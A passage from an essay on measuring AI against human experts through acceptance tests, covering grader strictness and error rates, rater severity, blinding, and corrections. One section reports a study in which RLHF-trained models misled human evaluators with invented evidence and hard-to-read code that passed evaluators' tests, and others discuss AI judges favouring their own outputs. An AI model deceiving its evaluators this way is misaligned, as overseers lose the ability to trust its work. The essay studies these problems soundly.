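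A recent benchmark shows something similar with real answers. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, gave three AI models 615 questions from business-school cases. An AI grader checked each answer against criteria from the instructor's solution. The researchers then scored the same answers twice, once with partial credit and once counting only answers that met every criterion.

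With partial credit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 88.4% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview came last with 81.6%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they scored 49.6% and 32.0%. The gap grew from 6.8 to 17.6 points, and the ratio of their scores rose from 1.08 to 1.55, while the ratio of their shortfalls from 100% fell from 1.59 to 1.35. The threshold model predicts both changes in ratio for a stricter standard. The match isn't exact, because partial credit is an average rather than an acceptance rate, and the comparison had no human solver. Patel and colleagues describe the all-or-nothing score as a conservative lower bound, since many instructors would be satisfied with an answer that missed one item.

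### When strictness changes the winner

So far the system has been ahead at every threshold, and strictness has only changed the size of its lead. If one solver is more consistent than the other, strictness can also change which one is ahead.

Suppose the system and the expert are equally good on average, but the quality of the system's solutions varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 against the expert's 1. A lenient evaluator with a threshold of −1 accepts 97.7% of the system's solutions and 84.1% of the expert's, a ratio of 1.16. A strict evaluator with a threshold of 1 accepts 2.3% and 15.9%, a ratio of 0.14. Because the system is more consistent, it rarely produces work bad enough for the lenient evaluator to reject or good enough for the strict one to accept. Two research groups could both follow the definition correctly and report the same system as superhuman or far below human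 level, depending on which evaluator they used.

A better average doesn't rule this out. With the expert's curve fixed at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a steadier system with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the same acceptance rate as the expert at the threshold

t = μ / (1 − σ)

and falls behind at any higher one. If μ and σ are both 0.5, the crossing comes at a threshold of 1. An evaluator at threshold 0 would then report a ratio of 1.68. One at threshold 2 would accept about 17 of the expert's solutions for every one of the system's.

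Current AI systems might well have the opposite problem: they are good most of the time and occasionally terrible. A bell curve represents that badly. Suppose nine-tenths of a system's solutions follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the remaining tenth contain a blunder that any evaluator would reject. Under a lenient evaluator with a threshold of −2, the expert's acceptance rate is 97.7% and the system's is about 90%, a ratio of 0.92. Under a strict evaluator with a threshold of 1, the system's acceptance rate is 2.84 times the expert's.

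The right threshold depends on what the work is for. Someone hiring a pharmacist mostly wants to avoid bad prescriptions, so a low threshold is more relevant. A publisher choosing one manuscript in fifty cares more about a high threshold. If the system's curve and the expert's curve have different shapes, there may be no single answer to whether the system is better.

Experimenters can check for unequal spread if they have acceptance rates at two or more thresholds. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies signal detection theory to language models and lists a similar check as an advantage of the full theory, since fitting an unequal-variance model shows whether the two curves differ in width. In an acceptance test, experimenters can plot z(p_S) against z(p_E) for each threshold. If both curves are bell-shaped, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the expert's standard deviation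 divided by the system's. For the steady system above, the points are (1, 2) at threshold −1 and (−1, −2) at threshold 1. The slope is 2, which is correct because the system's work varies half as much as the expert's.

### Strictness is different from error

All the evaluators so far have applied their standards perfectly. Evaluators also make mistakes, and these affect the ratio in a different way. To separate the two, take tasks where each answer is simply right or wrong, and write q for the true share of a solver's answers that are right. The false-acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong answers the evaluator accepts. The false-rejection rate, b, is the share of right answers the evaluator rejects. The acceptance rate is then

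p = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

The first term represents the right answers that the evaluator accepts, and the second represents the wrong answers it accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for AI graders, in slightly different notation.

Suppose 90% of the system's answers and 60% of the expert's are right, so the true ratio is 1.5.

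| Evaluator's errors | p_S | p_E | Acceptance ratio | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| False rejections only (b = 0.3) | 0.63 | 0.42 | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| False acceptances only (a = 0.3) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 1.29 | 4.00 |
| Both (a = b = 0.3) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.22 | 1.35 |

False rejections don't affect the acceptance ratio, because the evaluator rejects the same fraction of each solver's right answers and that fraction cancels when you divide. False acceptances do affect it, because the weaker solver has more wrong answers for the evaluator to accept. The rejection ratio is instead distorted by false rejections, while false acceptances cancel.

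All of this assumes that both solvers face the same two error rates. An evaluator who is, say, more easily fooled by a system's fluent mistakes than by an expert's clumsy ones breaks the assumption, and the ratio can then be wrong in either direction. While the assumption holds, things are safer. The formula rearranges to

p = a + (1 − a − b)q

so the difference between the two acceptance rates is the true difference multiplied by (1 − a − b). As long as a and b add up to less than 1, the evaluator's errors can shrink the better solver's lead but can't exaggerate or reverse it.

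The rearranged formula also shows which solvers gain from grading errors. Lee and colleagues use the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This grader overrates any solver whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any solver above it. It would raise the expert's score in this report's example from 60% to 66% and lower the system's from 90% to 84%.

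False acceptances distort results most on hard tasks, where few answers are right. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count rare events in linked medical records. In an example from *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, an event happens to 10% of one group and 5% of another, a true ratio of 2. If the records include 90% of real events but also show an event for 5% of the people who had none, the observed ratio is 1.46, and slightly more than half of the second group's recorded events never happened. If an evaluator with the same error rates judged two solvers who succeed on 10% and 5% of very hard problems, the ratio of their acceptance rates would also be 1.46.

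*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports a similar result for odds ratios in simulated vaccine studies. The estimated odds ratio had almost no bias when the only errors were missed cases, equally common in both groups. When the test also gave a false positive for 1% of healthy people, the estimate was up to 1.38 times the true odds ratio, which makes the vaccine look less effective.

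AI graders can be much more likely to accept bad work than to reject good work. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had language models check feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. With a false acceptance rate of 75% and a false rejection rate of 4%, the true ratio of 1.5 in the example would appear as 1.07.

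A grader of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) erred the other way. In a check against human annotators, it wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which works out to rejecting 15% of the right answers and accepting about 3% of the wrong ones. In the same example, a grader with these error rates would give 1.47, very close to the true value, even though it rejects so many right answers.

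However, the legal grader's rejections may not all have been errors. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but not specific enough, and the human annotators would have accepted them. If the approval guidelines require a specific answer, the grader was right to reject these and the humans were lenient. Without written guidelines, nobody can tell whether such a rejection is strict or mistaken.

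An evaluator who can't perfectly tell right answers from wrong ones can reduce false acceptances only by increasing false rejections, and vice versa. Suppose right answers look better to the evaluator than wrong ones by two standard deviations on average. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the evaluator makes each kind of error 16% of the time and reports a ratio of 1.36 when the true ratio is 1.5. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation cuts false acceptances to 2% but increases false rejections to 50%, and the reported ratio rises to 1.46. Lowering it by one standard deviation from the halfway point swaps those two error rates, and the ratio falls to 1.18. The strictest of these three thresholds therefore gives the best estimate of the ratio, even though it rejects half of all right answers. But it underestimates the gap between the solvers more than the halfway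 threshold does, giving 14 points rather than 20, when the true gap is 30.

When answers are right or wrong, there is a true ratio, and a stricter evaluator tends to get closer to it. The table of five thresholds is different because it covers solutions that are only better or worse, as with essays or captions. There is no true ratio in that case, and the measured ratio keeps rising with the threshold.

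If experimenters know a and b, they can run the formula backwards to recover the true share of right answers:

q = (p − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0, the correction converts acceptance rates of 0.93 and 0.72 back to 0.90 and 0.60. To estimate a and b, the experimenters need a calibration set of solutions already known to be right or wrong. The tasks with known solutions that Saralajew and colleagues suggest mixing in would work, provided the experimenters also submit some wrong answers on purpose. For a grader with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 that accepts 30% of the work, Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 calibration examples, even with unlimited test tasks. Using one correction for two models is also valid only if the grader's error rates are the same for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*,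 gives a real comparison in which a shared correction produced the wrong winner with high confidence.

### How much graders differ

Whether any of this matters in practice depends on how far apart evaluators' thresholds are. People who run examinations have measured this for decades under the name of severity. A common tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each piece of work and the severity of each grader from the same set of marks. For accept-or-reject verdicts, its simplest form is

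log(p / (1 − p)) = quality − severity

where p is the chance that a particular grader accepts a particular piece of work. In this model, a stricter grader lowers the odds of acceptance for every solution by the same factor. For any two solutions, the odds ratio is therefore the same whoever does the grading, which is a further point in its favour over the acceptance ratio. To separate quality from severity, though, graders must overlap, so that some of them mark the same work.

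In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, marked 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked 189 points below them, a difference of 219 points on the same essays. The human scores are an uncertain baseline because they came from practice websites that don't identify their markers, but the difference between the models doesn't depend on them.

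All twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Researchers often choose AI graders by their correlation with human scores, but correlation doesn't show whether one grader is stricter than another. If one grader always gives 100 points less than another, both have the same correlation with the human scores.

The spread of 219 points is about 1.2 standard deviations of the human scores. In the earlier illustration, where the system is half a standard deviation better than the expert, two evaluators that far apart could have thresholds of −0.6 and 0.6. The first would report an acceptance ratio of 1.19 and the second 1.68.

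Trained human graders differ much less in strictness than AI graders do. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each marked. The two people's average marks differed by about 1% of the scale, while the AI graders' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Even after allowing for the wider spread expected from eleven graders than from two, the AI graders' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans'. On one set, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, essays that the second human marker passed but the typical AI grader failed made up 66% of the total. The figure is 4% when the first human marker replaces the AI grader.

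These evaluators were trained to use a scoring guide, so they may not be typical of experts. The specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions, for example, often disagreed about which ones were acceptable. Sunkavalli's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, although he set the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

How much harsher AI graders are also varies. On two of the four English sets, they marked good essays down more than weak ones. On a third there was no such pattern, and on the fourth they marked weak essays down more. A grader that is especially hard on good work will understate the better solver's lead.

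Strictness also varies with what is being judged. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models to rate social media comments for hatefulness, and placed the models on a scale derived from more than 11,000 human annotators. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median human, which makes them stricter if acceptance means passing a comment as harmless. Yet they were generally less likely than expected to agree that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. The models seemed to read the severe questions literally and use the general label "hate speech" broadly, so the same grader could be strict on one criterion and lenient on another.

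*UDHRBench* (2026) found that AI judges looking for human rights violations erred in different directions. ChatGPT flagged acceptable responses more often than it missed violations, while Grok, Gemini and Fanar did the opposite. Fanar missed about 14 or 20 violations for every false alarm, depending on the prompt, but only about five when the prompt included worked examples.

Adjusting for severity doesn't make an AI grader interchangeable with a human one. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted Rasch models to human and AI ratings of 1,600 news summaries, then examined which ratings remained hard to predict after accounting for quality and severity. Quality estimates from three human experts and the seven larger AI judges had a correlation of 0.69, but the two groups' patterns of which cases were hard to judge had a correlation of only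 0.09. The AI judges had particular trouble assessing whether a summary was consistent with its source, while the humans had more trouble with coherence.

### Reporting more than one threshold

The simplest remedy is to collect grades instead of accept-or-reject verdicts and calculate acceptance rates at several cutoffs. If evaluators mark solutions from 1 to 5, the experimenters can report the share of each solver's work that got at least a 2, at least a 3, and so on. This avoids the problem with dividing average marks, because each cutoff gives an ordinary acceptance rate. The MYCIN trial, which had three ratings, could have reported one rate for prescriptions that evaluators called equivalent to their own and another that also included acceptable alternatives. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, used two acceptance cutoffs when it had software maintainers review AI and human code.

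If the system is ahead at every cutoff tested, changing the strictness within that range won't change the winner. If the two lines cross, the experimenters should report where, since any single ratio would depend on an arbitrary choice of cutoff.

A graded scale only helps if raters use its steps in order. Sachdeva and Boudol checked whether each step up the scale was harder to reach than the one before, as "strongly agree" should be harder to reach than "agree". For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the AI raters' steps were in no consistent order. The AI raters still agreed closely with one another on most questions, so high agreement doesn't prove that a scale works.

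Publishing the approval guidelines lets readers judge how high the threshold was and lets others repeat the test with it. For an AI grader, the guidelines include the full prompt and the exact model version. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring instructions, the ranking of graders from lenient to strict barely changed in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points on the same essays. An experimenter who graded the expert's work with the older version and the system's with the newer one would have given the expert a large lead unrelated to the quality of the work.

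Asking the same model to mark each essay again makes the average mark more stable, but no closer to the human standard. Comparing the model's marks with human marks on a small sample does help. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed when graded by Nova Lite, one of the strictest graders. Shifting Nova Lite's marks by the average gap between its marks and the human scores on 100 essays cut this to 10%. But another 16% of all the essays then passed on Nova Lite's marks and failed on their human scores, so it was still wrong about a quarter of them.

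Finally, each evaluator should judge the same share of the system's solutions as of the expert's. Suppose a lenient evaluator with a threshold of −1 and a strict one with a threshold of 1 share the judging, and the system is again half a standard deviation better than the expert. The lenient evaluator's verdicts give a ratio of 1.11 and the strict one's give 1.94, so both show the system ahead. But suppose the lenient evaluator gets 80% of the expert's solutions and only 20% of the system's, with the rest going to the strict one. If the experimenters pool the verdicts, the expert's acceptance rate is 70% and the system's is 43%. The resulting ratio of 0.62 makes the system look much worse than the expert, even though it is better.

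## When evaluators accept wrong work or miss better work

An acceptance shows only that one evaluator thought the work met the approval guidelines. If the evaluator misjudges both solvers' work equally often, the better solver will still have the higher acceptance rate, but it may not if the mistakes favour one solver.

Suppose the expert gets 70% of the tasks right and the system gets 60%. The evaluator accepts every right answer, but also accepts 30% of the expert's wrong answers and 60% of the system's. The acceptance rates are then 79% for the expert and 84% for the system, so the acceptance ratio is 1.06 when the ratio of correct answers is 0.86. The experimenters couldn't detect this error from the verdicts alone.

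### When the work gives its author away

Even with the names removed, evaluators may guess that an answer came from a machine if it arrives in ten seconds or runs to three polished pages. Experimenters can hide differences in speed by releasing every answer after the same delay, and reduce differences in length by setting a word limit. Style is harder to hide, because anyone who rewrites both solvers' answers in the same style may also improve or worsen them.

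A recognisable source matters only if the evaluator treats it differently. Suppose an evaluator dislikes AI work and, whenever they suspect a machine, rejects a fraction d of the solutions they would otherwise accept. They suspect a share r of the system's acceptable solutions and a share f of the expert's. Then

measured ratio = unprejudiced ratio × (1 − r × d) / (1 − f × d)

Suppose both solvers' acceptance rates would be 80% without the prejudice, and d is 0.2. If the evaluator suspects that 60% of the system's work and 20% of the expert's came from AI, the rates fall to 70.4% and 76.8%, and the ratio is 0.92. If the evaluator suspects 40% of each, both rates fall but the ratio stays at 1. The prejudice therefore doesn't change the ratio if the evaluator's suspicions are no better than guesses. If the evaluator favours AI work, d is negative and the ratio errs in the system's favour.

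*MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts case reports on rare diseases from a patient's notes and images. In a blinded study, 32 experienced clinicians each judged five pairs of reports, with one generated and one published report in each pair. Twenty-six of the 32 picked out the generated report in at most three of their five pairs.

That is the count expected from guessing, since someone who guesses on five pairs has a 26/32 chance of getting at most three right. The result doesn't rule out a slight ability to recognise AI work, because the expected count would still be about 24 if clinicians were right 55% of the time. The count also includes anyone who was wrong about all five pairs, who may have been able to tell the two kinds of report apart but mixed up which kind was the AI's.

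The clinicians more often preferred the generated report. They could hardly tell which report was generated, so a bias for or against AI is unlikely to explain the preference. They may have thought the generated report was better, or liked its style. The study is a preprint from PediaMed AI, the company that develops the system, so an independent replication would be useful.

Blinding also seems to work better for stronger systems. Chu and colleagues had AI judges compare generated reports with published ones, and the two were hard to tell apart 69% of the time for their strongest version and 32% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model with the same tools. A prejudice against AI would therefore lower a weak system's acceptance rate more than a strong one's, and exaggerate the progress from one to the other.

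After the last verdict in any acceptance test, the experimenters can ask evaluators which submissions they think came from a machine. The answers give r and f, but not d. If evaluators rejected more of the work they suspected, they may have been prejudiced, or they may have suspected it because it was bad. To separate the two, the experimenters would have to lie to the evaluators by labeling work "human" or "AI" at random, then see whether the same work is rejected more often under one label.

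### Should evaluators know that an AI is involved?

The NEC design already hides the fact that an AI is taking part. Saralajew and colleagues present this as an advantage over an earlier test by Biessmann and Treu, in which people judged whether an explanation came from a human or a machine and so had to know that both were involved.

Experimenters now often conceal less from evaluators. Chu's clinicians knew that each pair contained a generated report, since they had to find it. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes that companies show graders human and AI work in random order, without its source. The procedure doesn't require anyone to hide that AI produced some of the work.

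Full concealment has also become less practical, because some evaluators will now assume that unsigned work may come from a machine, and the experimenters won't know which ones.

Concealing the AI's involvement from evaluators also raises a problem of consent, which Saralajew and colleagues don't discuss. An expert might reasonably refuse to spend days on verdicts that somebody will use to argue for replacing people in the expert's field. Research ethics committees generally allow concealment only when the study can't work without it and the risk is small, and they expect the researchers to explain themselves afterwards. An acceptance test on old cases could meet those conditions. The MYCIN evaluators didn't know that a computer was involved, but they were judging prescriptions for past patients, so the concealment endangered nobody. Concealment would be much harder to justify if the verdicts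 decided what treatment someone received.

It is usually better to tell evaluators that the submissions may come from people or from software, without giving the proportions. They can then consent to the study's real purpose. Their suspicions may lower both solvers' acceptance rates, but the ratio won't change if both rates fall by the same proportion.

### Errors that look right

One solver can fool even a perfectly fair evaluator more often than the other does. Modern language models are a particular concern because developers commonly train them on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training can reward the model for sounding right even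 when it is wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with human evaluators on two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (close to 4,000 words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and they had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

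The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared evaluators' verdicts on the same model's answers before and after RLHF. They didn't tell evaluators which version had produced an answer, and no evaluator saw the same question twice. For the passages, they tried two sources of predicted ratings, one specific to this task and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers.

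| Task and source of ratings | Change in human approval | False acceptance, before → after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely improved in any of the three cases. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions got wrong. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

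The wrong answers had become harder to catch, though the evaluators worked at least as hard. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were also harder to read, which left evaluators relying on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

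Different false-acceptance rates could distort an acceptance ratio. In the first row, the rates are 65% for the system and 41% for the expert. If both were right half the time, and the evaluator accepted 80% of right answers from either, the system's acceptance rate would be 72.5% and the expert's 60.5%, a ratio of 1.20 between two equally good solvers. A system that was never right would still beat the expert, with an acceptance rate of 65%.

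Later work has cast doubt on how far ordinary training produces this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages off after 482 tokens. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The model that predicted ratings didn't see the passage, so it could reward plausible arguments but not correct answers. The training also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

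Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the passages with general ratings, using full passages, a newer model and a prompt that let the model reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy was close to chance, but it didn't fall as the predicted ratings rose, as it had in the original set-up. Their summary attributes that fall entirely to the missing text, but this result suggests that the older model or the prompt may also have contributed.

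Wen's team said it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also lack the full facts. But the original paper doesn't mention this limit and describes the training as standard practice, so its figures are poor evidence of how much a normal developer's RLHF would mislead people.

The human study's results are better evidence about evaluators. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that study, and their criticism concerns how the model became persuasive. Whatever the cause, evaluators working under a time limit accepted one model's wrong answers far more often than another's. Both models were small even by 2024 standards, and the evaluators weren't specialists, so the gap may be a different size when experts judge a current system.

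### AI evaluators judging AI work

Replacing the human evaluator with a language model can also bias the evaluation towards one solver. Ali and colleagues list self-preference among the known biases of AI judges, along with biases towards longer answers and answers in a particular position. A judge from the same family as the system may share its phrasing habits and misconceptions, and so rate its mistakes as reasonable. In the bank where they tried out their procedure, one project's original plan had the model grade its own work for coherence and invented facts. Under their rules, such scores can't count towards a decision.

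*MedCaseAgent* gives a recent example of how hard it is to rule out self-preference. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B judged the reports. All four were also competitors, and the strongest version of the system being tested runs on GPT-5.4. On average, the judges gave published human reports 75.6 points out of 100 and the strongest version's reports 83.2.

Human experts in a separate part of the study saw no such lead. Fourteen clinicians assessed reports on 30 unpublished hospital cases, with three clinicians per case. On average, they rated the quality of the generated reports 7.4 or 7.6 out of 10, depending on the form of the input, and the clinician-written reports 7.5. The contrast shows that the size of the system's lead depends heavily on who is judging and what they judge. It doesn't cleanly measure self-preference, because the cases were different and the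 clinicians in the blinded study of published reports did prefer the AI's version.

Chu and colleagues used judges from four model families so that no single judge would determine the score. This reduces the effect of a judge's preference for its own family. If GPT-5.4 added eight points to anything written by GPT-5.4, the four-judge average would rise by only two. But if all four judges prefer machine-written prose to human prose, averaging their scores doesn't reduce that preference.

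The AI judges agreed with clinicians on 23 to 26 of 30 assessments, depending on the aspect of quality. That is fairly good agreement, but it doesn't show which solver benefited from the four to seven disagreements. They could be harmless noise, or they could all favour the system.

To find out, experimenters need human verdicts on a random sample of each solver's work. Ali and colleagues recommend a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses such a sample to correct the AI judge:

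corrected rate = judge's acceptance rate on all the work − average of (judge's verdict − human's verdict) on the sample

Suppose an AI judge accepts 84% of the system's 400 solutions and 70% of the expert's 400, a ratio of 1.20. Humans then grade a sample of 50 from each set. The judge's acceptance rate is 12 points higher than the humans' on the system's sample and 2 points lower on the expert's. Correcting the judge's original rates for these differences gives 72% for both the system and the expert, a ratio of 1.00.

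The experimenters have to correct each solver's rate separately. If they pool the two samples, they subtract an average of 5 points from both rates, and the ratio becomes 1.22, slightly worse than before. Fifty human verdicts per solver are also rather few. If the judge and the humans disagreed on ten of the system's 50 solutions, the 95% interval for the 12-point correction runs from about 0 to 24 points.

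### Better work than the evaluator can recognise

The errors described so far mostly make the system look better than it is. An evaluator can also reject work because it is better than anything they know. Saralajew and colleagues reply, as in their AlphaFold example, that the evaluator only needs to check solutions. They add that if nobody can check a solution, even slowly, no way of assessing the system would work.

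AlphaFold is a favourable case because laboratory measurements can show whether a prediction is right, whatever the evaluator believes. Much expert work can't be checked this way. People may still dispute the merit of a legal strategy or a thirty-year investment plan after the outcome is known, because nobody sees what would have happened under the alternative.

The reply can also fail when a check exists but the evaluator doesn't have time for it. The questions in Wen's passage task have reliable answers, because groups of three to five people worked them out without a time limit. Evaluators given three minutes accepted 41% to 70% of the wrong answers. "Able to check" therefore has to mean able to check within the time the experiment allows, and a busy specialist may not have enough time.

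Guidelines can also build in the assumption that experts already have the best answer. Ali and colleagues score a draft partly by how many key elements it shares with an expert's model answer, and acknowledge that the list of elements reflects one expert's view. A system that identifies an important risk missing from the list gets no credit for it. Their measure of invented content also counts a true statement as an error if it comes from a source outside the permitted set, although a bank has good reason to want traceable statements. Similarly, Chu and colleagues give a report full marks for the order of its figures only if the order matches the published article, so a different order scores zero even if it is clearer.

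The most serious case is a mistake that the evaluator shares with the baseline expert. Suppose a profession's standard answer is right on 80% of tasks. The expert always gives the standard answer, and the evaluator, who had the same training, always accepts it. The system is right every time, but the evaluator accepts only the answers that match the standard one and a quarter of the others. The system's acceptance rate is therefore 85% and the expert's is 100%, which gives a ratio of 0.85, while the ratio of their actual accuracy is 1.25. A more careful evaluator with the same training wouldn't necessarily help.

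Giving both solvers the same tasks would at least expose the problem, because their answers would conflict on the 20% of tasks where the standard answer is wrong. The experimenters could then limit slow, thorough checks to those tasks. Matching answers are either both right or both wrong, so they don't affect the difference between the solvers. But this still assumes that someone can carry out the checks.

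### A ceiling and a floor when nobody knows the truth

Xu and colleagues compare only how often people and a model give the same label. Because there is no evaluator, a persuasive argument can't influence the result.

Start with the ceiling on the average annotator's accuracy. Write q_i for the share of items that annotator i labels correctly. Nobody can observe q_i, because nobody has the true labels. Xu and colleagues assume that annotators are positively correlated, meaning that i is at least as likely to be right on the items that j gets right as on items in general. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so

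P(i and j agree) ≥ P(i right | j right) × q_j ≥ q_i × q_j

Each annotator also agrees with themselves 100% of the time, which is at least q_i × q_i. With K annotators there are K² pairs, counting these self-pairs. Averaged over all of them, the products q_i × q_j equal the square of the average accuracy. Taking square roots gives

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all K² pairs)

This ceiling holds even without the assumption. If a share r of the annotators is right about an item, two annotators picked at random, with repeats allowed, agree on it with probability at least r². The average of r² over all items is at least the square of the average r.

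With few annotators, the self-pairs raise the ceiling substantially. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a lower ceiling that leaves them out, but the annotators' average accuracy isn't guaranteed to stay below it. Suppose one of two annotators is always right and the other is right half the time, on a task with two possible labels. They agree on 50% of items, so the lower ceiling is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, but their average accuracy is 0.75.

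The floor under the model's accuracy requires a different assumption. Let G be the annotators' pooled label, such as the majority vote, and M the model's label. When G is wrong, the model must be more likely to give the true label than to give any particular wrong one. The agreement between them splits into two parts:

P(M = G) = P(M = G | G right) × P(G right) + P(M = G | G wrong) × P(G wrong)

When G is right, matching it means being right. When G is wrong, the assumption says that the model matches it no more often than it gives the true label. Replacing "M = G" with "M right" in both terms can therefore only increase the total, which then equals the model's true accuracy. So

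model's accuracy ≥ its agreement with the pooled label

The right-hand side is the ordinary test score, so under this assumption that score is a minimum.

For example, five annotators of the SNLI dataset judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two different annotators agreed on about 77.3% of the test items, and the square root of 0.773 is 0.879. Pairing each annotator with themselves as well adds 5 self-pairs to make 25 pairs in total. This raises the average agreement to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.773 = 0.818, which gives a guaranteed ceiling of 0.904 on the average annotator's accuracy. The model SemBERT matched the majority label on 91.9% of items. If the floor holds, SemBERT's accuracy is at least 1.5 points above the average annotator's, and the true ratio of the two is at least 1.02.

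Xu and colleagues calculated 99.99% confidence in SemBERT's lead using the lower ceiling. The same formula gives about 70% with the guaranteed ceiling. But the formula is very conservative, and a lead of 1.5 points on 10,000 test items is unlikely to be due to chance.

Their other results, from 2021, were less decisive. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, the model StructBERT scored 97.1% against ceilings of 93.9% and 96.0%, but with only 1,821 items the confidence was 62%. On film reviews with five possible labels, the best model scored 59.1%, well below even the lower ceiling of 66.0%.

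The floor on the model's accuracy is still the weak point, because it fails if the model has learned the annotators' mistakes. Suppose SNLI's majority label is wrong on 6% of items. If SemBERT repeats that wrong label on 4% of all items and gives the true label on 1%, its real accuracy is 91.9 − 4 + 1 = 88.9%. That is below the ceiling on the annotators' accuracy, so the method could not show that SemBERT beats them.

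Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on images where people had to say which colour or shape was most common and a computer supplied the correct answer. Both assumptions held. When the pooled label for shape was wrong, a weaker model was right 58% of the time and a stronger one 89%. But these models had learned from computer-generated images, so the test left out the most important case, in which models learn from the annotators' labels. The researchers recommend collecting a small number of true labels wherever possible to check the assumptions.

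### Planting answers that are known to be wrong

A small set of known answers is just as useful in an acceptance test. Experimenters can include solutions they know are wrong and measure false acceptance directly, as the share of those solutions that the evaluator accepts.

Ali and colleagues include a reviewer catch rate in their procedure, the share of planted defects that a reviewer detects. They haven't yet measured it, but they guess that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the defects in fluent drafts with citations, and that the rate falls as a system's errors become rarer.

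If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors in cleaner drafts, a better system may not reduce the number of errors that remain after review. In the bank's trial, human graders found that 3.2% of the sentences in one model's credit memos lacked support in the sources, against 1.6% for another's. A reviewer who caught 70% of the first model's errors would let through 0.96% of its sentences. If the second model's cleaner drafts made the reviewer less careful, so that they caught only 40% of its errors, the same share would get through.

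Planted errors need to resemble real ones, because an evaluator who spots every misspelt drug name may still miss a wrong dose with a plausible citation. Each solver's set is best drawn from that solver's own past mistakes, identified by slow checking. If the evaluator accepts 30 of the system's 50 planted errors and 20 of the expert's 50, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 39. With 100 planted errors per solver and the same acceptance rates, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 34.

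Experimenters can also check whether an evaluator rejects correct work by planting unorthodox answers that later proved right, provided the evaluator doesn't already know that they did. This only covers discoveries that people have since accepted, because no one can plant a correct answer that every human would still reject.

With separate error rates for each solver, the experimenters can correct each acceptance rate. In the earlier example, the evaluator accepted 65% of the system's wrong answers and 80% of its right ones. The system's 72.5% acceptance rate corrects to the true figure of 50% right. But if the experimenters had used planted errors to estimate false acceptance at 60%, the corrected figure would be 62.5%, and an estimate of 70% would make it 25%. An evaluator who accepts wrong answers nearly as often as right ones provides little information, so the experimenters would do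 better to pay for slower checking than to collect more verdicts.

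## Which human expert counts as the baseline

The acceptance ratio depends on which expert is the baseline, because that expert's acceptance rate is the denominator. MYCIN's ratio is 1.17 against the average specialist, 1.04 against the best of the five, and 1.53 against the weakest.

### Four claims from one experiment

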